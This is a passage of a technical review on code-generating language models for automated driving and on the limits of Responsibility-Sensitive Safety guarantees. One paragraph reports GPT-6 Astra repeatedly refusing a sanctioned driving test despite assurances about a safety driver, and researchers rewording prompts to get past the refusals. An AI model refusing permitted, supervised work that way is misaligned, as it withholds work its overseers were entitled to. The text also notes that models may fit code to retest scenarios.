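The study tested five language models in three conditions: without examples, with three worked examples, and after a person had commented on the model's programs in 100 other scenes. It compared them with a licensed human driver, who used the arrow keys on a keyboard, and two rule-based drivers that ignored the instructions. One rule-based driver followed the IDM in its lane, and the other also changed lanes using MOBIL.

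| Driver | Collisions (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0 and 20 of 98 |
| MOBIL | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0 and 15 of 98 |
| Human | 0.0 | 98.0 | 0 and 96 of 98 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0 and 20 of 98 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 4.1 | 72.4 | 4 and 71 of 98 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 1.0 | 84.7 | 1 and 83 of 98 |
| GPT-4, human feedback | 0.9 | 92.7 | 1 and 102 of 110 |

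The percentages are the same in both versions of the paper, and the last column is inferred from them. If all 500 test scenes had counted equally, every rate would be a multiple of 0.2 per cent, but 15.3 and 92.7 are not. The rates are all consistent with whole numbers of scenes out of 98 in the first two conditions and out of 110 with human feedback.

If so, no driver had more than four crashes, which is too few to rank them by safety. A driver that crashes in 3 per cent of its runs still has a 5 per cent chance of completing 98 runs without a crash. The difference between GPT-4's four crashes and the human's none is also inconclusive, because all four would fall on GPT-4's side about 6 per cent of the time if crashes had nothing to do with who was driving. The apparent improvement from 4.1 to 0.9 per cent is even weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that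 large in GPT-4's favour about 15 per cent of the time.

The rise in completed tasks, from 72.4 to 92.7 per cent, is much too large to be due to chance, although the totals differ, so the two conditions probably did not use exactly the same scenes. Human feedback did not help every model. Compared with three worked examples, it lowered Llama 2's completion rate from 63.3 to 32.7 per cent and PaLM 2's from 71.4 to 45.5 per cent.

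Llama 2 without examples had the same collision rate, completion rate and time-to-collision score as the IDM, and almost the same scores for steady speed and efficiency. Its programs probably failed with errors, leaving the fallback autopilot to drive. If so, the clean record was due to the autopilot. The IDM completed a fifth of the tasks without using the passenger's instructions.

The overall driving score depends heavily on these few crashes:

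driving score = completion rate × average score of completed runs − 500 × collision rate

With 98 runs, each crash lowers the score by 5.1 points. Without examples, GPT-4 completed 71 tasks and ChatGPT 40, but they scored 28.5 and 27.8 because GPT-4 crashed four times and ChatGPT once. The best published score is 64.0, for GPT-4 with human feedback, but applying the formula to the published component scores gives about 61. This reduces its lead over GPT-4 Turbo from 3.5 points to less than one.

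### What the time-to-collision score measures

Half of a completed run's score comes from time to collision, 30 per cent from steady speed and 20 per cent from finishing quickly. The first version of the paper counts steady speed as comfort, and the conference version counts it as safety. Both use the same formula for the time to collision with vehicle i:

τ = −(p₀ − pᵢ) · (v₀ − vᵢ) / |v₀ − vᵢ|²

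Here p₀ and v₀ are the ego vehicle's position and velocity, and pᵢ and vᵢ are the other vehicle's. The benchmark takes the smallest positive τ over all vehicles and all moments of the run. The run scores 100 if this value is above 2 seconds. Otherwise it scores 100 − 1/τ, with a minimum of zero.

This formula hardly penalises danger. A run with a time to collision of half a second still scores 98. If the positions are the vehicles' centres, two 5-metre cars closing at 10 metres per second in one lane are touching when the calculated time is half a second, so a run that narrowly avoided a crash would lose only about two points.

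The score also does not penalize tailgating, because two cars at the same speed have no finite time to collision, however small the gap. When the gap is closing, the 2-second limit is lenient. The scene in the first version of the paper, which RSS classifies as dangerous from the start, begins at 2.8 seconds and would receive a full score if τ never fell to 2 seconds.

Published averages are nevertheless quite low, such as 67.6 for GPT-4 with human feedback. A score below 90 requires a τ below 0.1 seconds, which two cars in the same lane can reach without touching only if they are closing at more than 50 metres per second. The low scores must therefore have another source, probably vehicles in other lanes. The formula gives the time until two vehicles are closest to each other, whether or not their paths meet. When the ego vehicle safely passes a car in the next lane, τ falls to almost zero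 as they draw level. If the benchmark's code follows the printed formula, a careful overtaking manoeuvre can lose more points than a near miss from behind.

Ma and colleagues calculate this average only over successful runs, so crashes do not affect it. Other cars may have caused some of the crashes, since the benchmark gives them randomly chosen driving styles, but the paper does not assign responsibility. The simulator tracks every position and speed at every step, so anyone who reruns the benchmark could record which distance became unsafe last and which car then failed to follow its proper response. This would show whether a program crashed because of its own driving or another car's, without requiring any new scenes.

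### Code without ready-made functions

LaMPilot's functions already contain much of the difficult control logic. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) at Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg tested models that had to write more of that logic themselves. They asked GPT-4 and five open models to write four driving functions in Python, with 20 attempts at each. A program succeeded only if it passed every test for its function in the esmini simulator.

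| Function | GPT-4, successes out of 20 | Best open model, successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move right when another vehicle is in the lane | 18 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 |
| Change lanes to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

The researchers invented the last task partly because it is less common in public code than cruise control, so a model is less likely to have memorised a solution. In the main test, another car cuts in 0.4 seconds ahead of the ego vehicle, about 13 metres at 120 km/h, and brakes immediately. RSS would require 21 metres even if both cars responded within half a second and could brake at 8 m/s². Under RSS the other driver would therefore be responsible for a crash, so the test examines the ego vehicle's duty to evade.

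Many of GPT-4's programs for the two harder tasks ran without errors but reacted too late, because they used a poor value for the safe distance or the time to collision. The researchers gave GPT-4 no hints about these values and suggest that engineers could tune them or take them from standards. RSS would supply a formula for the safe distance, but someone would still have to choose the braking rates.

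The study's list of common faults makes it possible to consider which ones LaMPilot's functions or an RSS checker would catch.

| Fault in the generated code | What would probably prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| Treats the first vehicle in the list as the one in front | A function that finds the vehicle in front |
| Uses too short a safe distance | An RSS checker with its own values |
| Divides by zero when both cars have the same speed | A fallback autopilot that takes over after an error |
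| Orders a one-lane move twice and leaves the road | A function that sets a fixed target lane |
| Reverses when told to brake | A test of the result before the program runs |

The fourth fault could also occur in LaMPilot. The published overtaking program looks up the right lane once and stores it, so repeating the command does no harm. If a program looked up "the lane to my right" at every step, it would get a new answer after each lane change, and the car could keep moving right. RSS has no rule against leaving the road, so its checker would not intervene unless another road user were too close.

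### Correcting code with simulation results

A model may be able to repair its program if it receives a description of the failure. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) built an automatic loop for this, described in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*. A simulator runs the program in seven traffic scenarios, and a script turns the logs into sentences, for example that the ego vehicle hit the overtaking car after 13.3 seconds. The model receives this report with its old code and writes a new version.

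For the evasive lane change, GPT-4 wrote 20 programs from scratch and corrected each one once, which gave 40 versions. The third version passed six of the seven scenarios, but none passed all seven until version 26, which was a correction of a program that had passed four.

Five of the 20 corrections improved the result. Six produced code that no longer ran or that crashed in some scenarios, and the other nine brought no improvement. The loop was still useful because it tested every version and kept the best. On adaptive cruise control, six of GPT-4's programs passed immediately and five more passed after correction.

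A pass after correction is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, because the correction prompt describes the scenarios on which the program is then retested. The model could fit its code to those seven cases. Testing the program on new scenarios would show whether it had.

The researchers intend the loop for the early stages of development, where engineers review the code. They showed it to about a dozen specialists at two car makers, who all called it useful or very useful. A passenger who wants to overtake cannot wait for version 26 the way a development team can. Newer models probably need fewer attempts, and LaMPilot's functions leave them less to get wrong, but a passenger's program would still need a simulation of the traffic around the car at that moment.

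### Cruise control that meets its specification

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which runs on a local computer. It wrote adaptive cruise control in C++, which car makers use for safety-critical software. Each version had to have the right structure, compile, follow industry coding rules and pass unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. After each failure the model tried again, but the details of failed unit tests were withheld so that it could not tailor its code to them.

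In three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass everything, including eight for the unit tests and 4.3 for the coding rules. The researchers then tested the three finished programs in CARLA behind a car that varied its speed at random, using a camera-based detector to find that car. All three programs kept a gap of roughly 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and none braked harder than 5 m/s².

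The programs met the specification, but the specification sets the normal following distance at 10 metres. With the response time and acceleration from the first RSS example, an ego vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² behind a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is safe at that distance only up to about 33 km/h. More attempts by the model would not reveal this problem, because every test checks the code against the same specification. An RSS checker would reveal it, because the safe distance it uses grows with speed.

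### Policies that improve against harder traffic

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write both the driving policies and the traffic they face. The policies control the steering, throttle and brake directly, without ready-made driving functions. In each round, the model proposes several changes to the current policy, and the system keeps the one that performs best. The model then proposes harder traffic, with more pedestrians, abrupt braking or drivers who run red lights, and the system keeps the version that causes the most failures.

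A new policy often forgets how to handle earlier traffic, so the system keeps the old policies too. It tests every policy in every environment and records the success rate of policy i in environment j as mᵢⱼ. It then chooses the probabilities pᵢ that give the best result in the worst environment:

p* = arg max over p of min over j of Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

At the start of each drive, the car picks one policy at random with these probabilities, which are the policy player's strategy in a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

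The researchers tested the policies in a CARLA town not used in training. The mixture scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the latest policy alone and 0.13 for an equal mixture of all the policies. These scores are averages over two full runs of the process, with 100 drives each, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.62 is uncertain. The gradual increase in difficulty mattered, because policies the model wrote directly for the hardest traffic consistently failed.

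A score of 0.71 means that roughly three drives in ten ended in a collision, a red-light violation or a timeout. The score counts all three equally, although a timeout is harmless by comparison. An RSS checker could reduce collisions without information about which policy the car had picked, but it might increase timeouts. The same adversarial search could also test the checker by looking for traffic in which a car that complies with RSS still crashes.

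The driving system in *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses code, but people specified that code in advance. The code predicts how the car would move under each candidate plan.

### When the model drives without a program

Generated code is still a small part of this field. Only three of the 31 systems in Cui and colleagues' overview produce code. Most of the others produce actions, trajectories, control signals or explanations.

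Cui and colleagues conclude that language models cannot drive directly without some adaptation. They cite tests of DiLu in HighwayEnv in which the model received no examples and the median run lasted fewer than five steps. For low-level control, they describe using a language model to support a conventional controller, either by translating the situation into mathematics that guides the controller or by reviewing how well it is working.

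That conclusion is now partly out of date, because GPT-6 Astra, which had no known training for driving, finished the cone course in DrivingBench, a test from September 2026. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, and the table shows how much of the course it completed.

| Model | Attempt 1 (%) | Attempt 2 (%) | Attempt 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 100 | not needed |
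| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | 45 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one such conversation per model, so the ranking could change if the conversations were repeated. The scores also depend on how close the car must be to the course's centre line for its progress to count. The limit is 4 metres, and with a limit of 3 metres, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would score 17 per cent instead of 49.

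GPT-6 Astra improved after its first failure by changing how it drove. It decided to move more slowly near bends, and on the second attempt it looked at the camera images 33 times instead of 13. It reached the finish area in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, a drive that would take a person less than a minute. A safety driver had to brake in all ten failed attempts.

During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when the prompt or the tools emphasised that the car was real. Assurances about the safety driver did not help. The researchers solved the problem by describing only the task and reporting less about the vehicle. In a system like LaMPilot, a refusal would be less disruptive because the ordinary autopilot would keep driving.

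Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models placed the lane on the wrong side of a line of cones. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between when the camera took the last image GPT-6 Astra received and when the model's commands took effect. LaMPilot-Bench could not reveal either problem, because its programs received exact lanes and positions from the simulator and read them again at every step.

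## Braking, sensing and other assumptions behind the guarantee

The proofs of RSS use exact positions and speeds, as the programs in LaMPilot-Bench do, and assume limits on how hard each car brakes. If these assumptions are false, the safety guarantee no longer holds, even when the code is correct. But RSS cannot do without them. As Hasuo points out, nobody can ensure future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles will behave.

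### Choosing the braking values

In the first worked example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the rear car stays 79 metres back. This distance assumes that the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that manufacturers do not design most cars to brake harder than 1 g, but 1 g is 9.8 m/s², which is already above the assumed limit, and some cars on public roads probably brake harder still. If the front car brakes at 9.8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum that RSS requires, they collide at about 33 km/h.

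Raising the assumed value to 9.8 m/s² would prevent this crash and lengthen the gap to about 90 metres. With no assumed limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would need the same 135 metres as behind a stationary car, which is too much for normal traffic. A driver cannot inspect the brakes of the car in front, so better engineering will not reveal the right value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose it, because it determines what drivers may assume about each other. The value could differ between human drivers and automated cars, and between dry roads and wet or icy ones.

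A regulator could instead limit how hard new cars can brake. Koopman and colleagues argue that owners would still fit better brakes and tyres, and that a strict limit would cause other crashes, because a car heading for an obstacle needs to brake as hard as it can.

### What regulators have set so far

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2022), lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider in certain traffic situations. IEEE (2024) published a separate guide to finding values for those assumptions. An amendment to the standard followed in 2025. IEEE states that neither the standard nor the guide guarantees the safety of the whole system.

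UN regulators have gone further for systems that keep a car in its lane automatically. Regulation 157 (United Nations, 2020) has been in force since January 2021. Its 2021 text, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, sets a minimum time headway that rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The table compares the resulting distances with those RSS requires when both cars travel at the same speed.

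| Speed | UN Regulation 157 | RSS, first worked example | RSS, Intel's suggested values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m | 6.5 m | 16 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m | 16.4 m | 32 m |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 30.2 m | 52 m |

With a half-second response time, RSS requires distances close to the UN ones when both cars travel at the same speed. The distances differ more when the speeds do, because the UN distance depends only on the speed of the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h behind a car doing 30, the UN distance is still 26.7 metres, while RSS requires 43.

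Regulation 157 also includes a scenario in which the car in front moves out of the lane and reveals another vehicle ahead. RSS may assign responsibility to nobody in this situation. Alms and colleagues describe this scenario and two others from the regulation in a paper for users of the traffic simulator SUMO.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The January 2026 draft required a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The draft relies on a safety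 case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single performance figure (the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will therefore probably have to justify their own assumption about how hard the car in front will brake.

More detailed rules may follow. China is preparing mandatory standards with more technical detail than the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), and GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules.

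Studies of human driving could inform the choice of parameter values. The IEEE group published a review of research on how road users move, and Koopman and colleagues cite a 2019 motorway simulation by Mattas and colleagues that compared RSS with human drivers under various parameter values. Such data can show how rarely drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but someone still has to decide what frequency is acceptable.

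### Friction, slopes and worn brakes

The other braking value, a_min,brake, has a larger effect on the gap. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the gap in the worked example from 79 metres to 39. It seems easier to establish because it concerns the ego vehicle itself, but Koopman and colleagues explain why it is still uncertain. Brakes wear out, fade when they overheat and work less well after a splash from a puddle. Tyres lose tread, and cold tyres grip less.

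The road can reduce braking further. Suppose the tyres can deliver 4 m/s² in total on a wet road. A 6 per cent downhill slope takes away about 0.6 m/s². A bend also reduces braking, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 20 m/s on a bend of 200 metres radius, turning needs 2 m/s². The braking and turning forces act at right angles, so √(4² − 2²), or about 3.5 m/s², remains for braking. If the bend is also on the slope, the car can slow down at only about 2.9 m/s².

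Koopman and colleagues calculate the effect on the safe distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The braking figures and distances below are theirs, and the road conditions are examples of what could produce those figures.

| Road | Ego vehicle brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 g | 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
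| Wet under both cars | 0.4 g | 0.6 g | 49.1 m |
| Wet under the ego vehicle, unknown under the front car | 0.4 g | 1.0 g | 70.3 m |
| Ice under the ego vehicle, good surface under the front car | 0.05 g | 1.0 g | 695.3 m |

Rain adds only about 9 metres to the required distance, and not knowing whether the front car has better grip adds another 21. In the third case, a car that kept the dry distance of 40.5 metres could hit the front car at about 55 km/h, even though its RSS checker would have classified the gap as safe until the braking began.

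The situation in the last row could arise on a snowy road if the front car brakes in a cleared tyre track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. Weather reports cannot show whether this is the case, because they describe average conditions over a stretch of road, while braking depends on the exact patches the tyres touch.

Conditions can also change during an emergency stop. Koopman and colleagues imagine a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the ego vehicle, even though the ego vehicle had left a large gap. They also list events that no choice of gap can fully cover, such as a boulder falling in front of the leading car or a lorry spilling its load. Hasuo excludes his comet example because nobody would blame the following driver, although the people in that car would still be hurt.

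### Proving safety for one set of conditions at a time

The simplest reply to this criticism is to assume worst-case values, but a car would then stay hundreds of metres behind the one in front on a dry summer day, which other drivers would not tolerate. Another reply is to put probability distributions into the formula. Koopman and colleagues reject this because it gives up much of the benefit of a proof. They also object to choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, since this hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

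One proposal divides the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, called micro operational design domains. One region might cover flat, dry motorways at 54 to 56 mph, and another icy hills at any speed. Each region has strict bounds on friction, slope and braking, so engineers can calculate a safe distance for its worst case and test that case on a track. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and uses that region's distance. If it is outside all of them, it switches to a defensive mode and usually stops.

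The car can switch regions before conditions change, for example by slowing down as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. It can also use clues about what is likely to happen. When a ball rolls into the street, a child is more likely to follow, so the car should switch to a region with very low speeds.

The proof then holds only if the car has identified its region correctly. Koopman and colleagues concede that this approach does not remove the uncertainty, and they leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work. But engineers now need to ask only whether the car can recognise ice in time, rather than whether one set of numbers suits every road. Recognising ice is still hard, and may require the car to test its own brakes occasionally. *VLM-CASE* relies on a model that interprets images to recognise the road surface, so a misjudged surface would produce a wrong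 safe distance.

### Cars that the sensors miss

RSS assigns no safe distance to a car that the sensors have not detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two dangerous kinds of sensing error: misses, which make a dangerous situation look safe, and ghosts, which make a safe one look dangerous. A ghost is dangerous when it causes the car to brake hard at high speed with another car behind it.

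Small errors of position can have the same effect. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and a stationary car is 150 metres ahead. A 5-metre error is about 3 per cent of that distance, but it can make a car in the lane appear to be on the roadside. The ego vehicle must start braking at 3 m/s² or more if the car is in the lane, but can drive on if it is on the roadside. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways errors relative to the lane.

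Their target for dangerous sensing errors is again 10⁻⁹ per hour. To avoid a billion hours of testing, they propose three subsystems that engineers develop separately with different technologies, for example cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three classify it as safe. The combined system then makes an error only when two subsystems make the same kind of error together. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for each kind of error, the probability of a miss or a ghost is at most

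6 c p²

The 6 comes from multiplying three pairs of subsystems by two kinds of error. The factor c describes how far the errors depend on each other, and it is 1 if they are independent. In that case, each subsystem is allowed one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to validate each subsystem.

That saving depends on c, which 100,000 hours of recordings cannot establish. If a shared weakness made joint errors a thousand times more common than they would be by chance, the combined system would fail about once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate. The recordings would still most likely contain no joint error.

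The evidence for a small c is therefore an engineering argument. Radar works in bad weather but can misread metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. The argument is convincing for weather but less convincing for something new on the road, which might confuse the software behind all three sensors.

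The computer scientist Tom Dietterich makes this point in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a 2024 essay that uses RSS to defend the idea of provable safety. A car can act cautiously only if it can measure how uncertain its perception is. He believes that nobody can guarantee this for objects unlike any in the training data, and concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved. IEEE 2846 does not settle the matter, because it excludes errors of perception and prediction.

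### Delay and computing outside the car

The response time ρ has to cover everything from the sensors to the brakes, which is harder when part of the computing happens outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, June 2026) considers a car that sends its data over a mobile network to a nearby server, which plans the car's path and sends it back. Offloading saves energy and computing power on board but takes longer.

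They measured the delay in simulation by making an object appear in front of the car and timing its reaction, 500 times for each arrangement. In 99 per cent of runs, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds when it planned its own path and within 0.450 seconds when the server did. With the other values from the first worked example, these delays give safe distances of 71 and 77 metres at 30 metres per second.

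The car may use the server only while the situation is safe. Between "safe" and "dangerous", Dehler and colleagues add a "guarded" state, in which the gap is too short for the server's delay but long enough for the car to switch back and plan for itself. Switching takes 0.054 seconds if the onboard planner is already running slowly in the background, and 0.096 seconds otherwise. In the example, the guarded state covers gaps from about 73 to 77 metres. The car prepares its own planner in this range. Below about 73 metres, it takes over from the server and makes its proper response.

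In eight drives on public roads, the guarded state prevented an unnecessary switch seven times. The situation became dangerous ten times, and in four of these it did not pass through the guarded state first, so the car had no time to prepare.

A proof requires a limit that the delay never exceeds, so a figure that holds 99 per cent of the time is not enough. Dehler and colleagues note that a car making ten decisions a second would exceed that figure about once every ten seconds, but they consider the figure sufficient for their evaluation because the next decision comes a tenth of a second later. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the next decision will also be late if a network fault slows several in a row.

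### Blame and harm

Even if every assumption holds, RSS guarantees only that a compliant car will not be responsible for a crash. The 2024 essay shows how easily this guarantee can be overstated. It originally stated that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road could be slippery, the software could misread the road layout, or a pedestrian could ignore the rules. The revised essay changed "have" to "cause", added a list of exceptions and, at Dietterich's suggestion, put the assumptions into the title.

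The author defended the narrower claim by arguing that no car can prevent every collision. On a shared road, safety has to mean that each person behaves responsibly, and a system would need to control everybody to guarantee more. The critic doubted that anyone cares about responsibility for its own sake, and argued that a car could follow RSS and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. The author replied that RSS gives pedestrians priority on residential streets. This answers the objection for pedestrians in plain view, but when a child is hidden behind a parked car, the permitted speed still depends on how fast children are assumed to run.

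Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an oily road. It could be a saboteur, or the driver of a lorry that tipped over by accident. If the road is icy, it could be the city that did not spread salt. RSS avoids such questions by defining responsibility as a failure to make the proper response. This definition is clear, but a court may assign responsibility differently.

A car that detects ghosts, meaning objects that do not exist, can be blameless under RSS and still put its passengers in danger. Suppose it often brakes for ghosts at 7 m/s². The front car's only duty under RSS is to brake no harder than 8 m/s², so every driver who runs into it is responsible, but its passengers would still suffer repeated rear-end collisions.

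The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than in a comparable vehicle with a human driver. The car that brakes for objects that aren't there could fail this test without ever being to blame. Avoiding blame is a useful minimum for a driving policy, and engineers can prove that a policy meets it, but they also need to count injuries.

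RSS also divides responsibility rather bluntly, since the order of events determines who must act. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues instead try to learn from recorded driving how people share responsibility for avoiding a collision. They criticise RSS and similar methods for fixed or worst-case assumptions that do not hold in practice.

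Their method first calculates the total correction R that two cars must make to stay safe. In simplified form, each car i must then contribute at least

R / 2 + γᵢ, where γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0

If γ is zero for both cars, each contributes half of the required reduction in closing speed. If they must reduce it by 4 metres per second every second, and the merging car has a γ of 1 while the car already in the lane has −1, the merging car contributes 3 and the other car 1. The condition on the sum of the γ values ensures that the two contributions cover the full reduction. The values depend on the situation, and the learning procedure looks for the smallest ones that fit the recorded driving.

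The approach could reduce excessive caution in automated driving, but Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that a recording does not show whether a driver slowed down out of duty or wanted to go slower. It also shows how drivers actually share the work, which may not be how they should share it. The guarantee still requires every driver to contribute their share, so it can fail if one driver is careless, as in RSS.

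### Which problems generated code makes worse

Ice, slopes and worn brakes limit a car's braking in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote its driving program. If an RSS checker runs outside that program, the program cannot change the checker's braking values. A generated program can still make the car depend on those values more often by driving faster or following more closely.

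Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect ordinary sensing errors to do little harm, because a comfortable driving policy usually stays well clear of the unsafe distance. An error of 2 metres is unimportant when a car has 20 metres to spare. But if the language model's program shortens the time headway for a passenger in a hurry, that margin disappears. The RSS checker would not restore it, because it uses the same wrong measurements.

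Generated code also weakens the case for testing sensors on recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use recordings of human drivers, and argue that any reasonable driving policy would only slightly change what the sensors encounter. A program written by a language model may not be reasonable in this sense.

Where the program runs determines whether it adds to the response time ρ. If the checker has its own process, a slow program delays a lane change but not the emergency braking. A language model on a distant server adds no further delay as long as it only writes the program in advance. If each braking command had to wait for the generated code, ρ would have to include that code's slowest step, which nobody would have measured for a newly written program.

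The small regions that Koopman and colleagues propose may also depend on the car's planned manoeuvres. Engineers do not know these in advance when the code is generated from a passenger's spoken request. A fixed set of functions helps because a program that can set only a lane, a speed and a headway can perform few manoeuvres.

The UN's safety cases raise a similar difficulty, because a manufacturer has to argue that a car is safe enough before selling it, and most of the programs the car will run will not have been written by then. The argument would have to rest on the functions and the checker, which stay the same from one program to the next.
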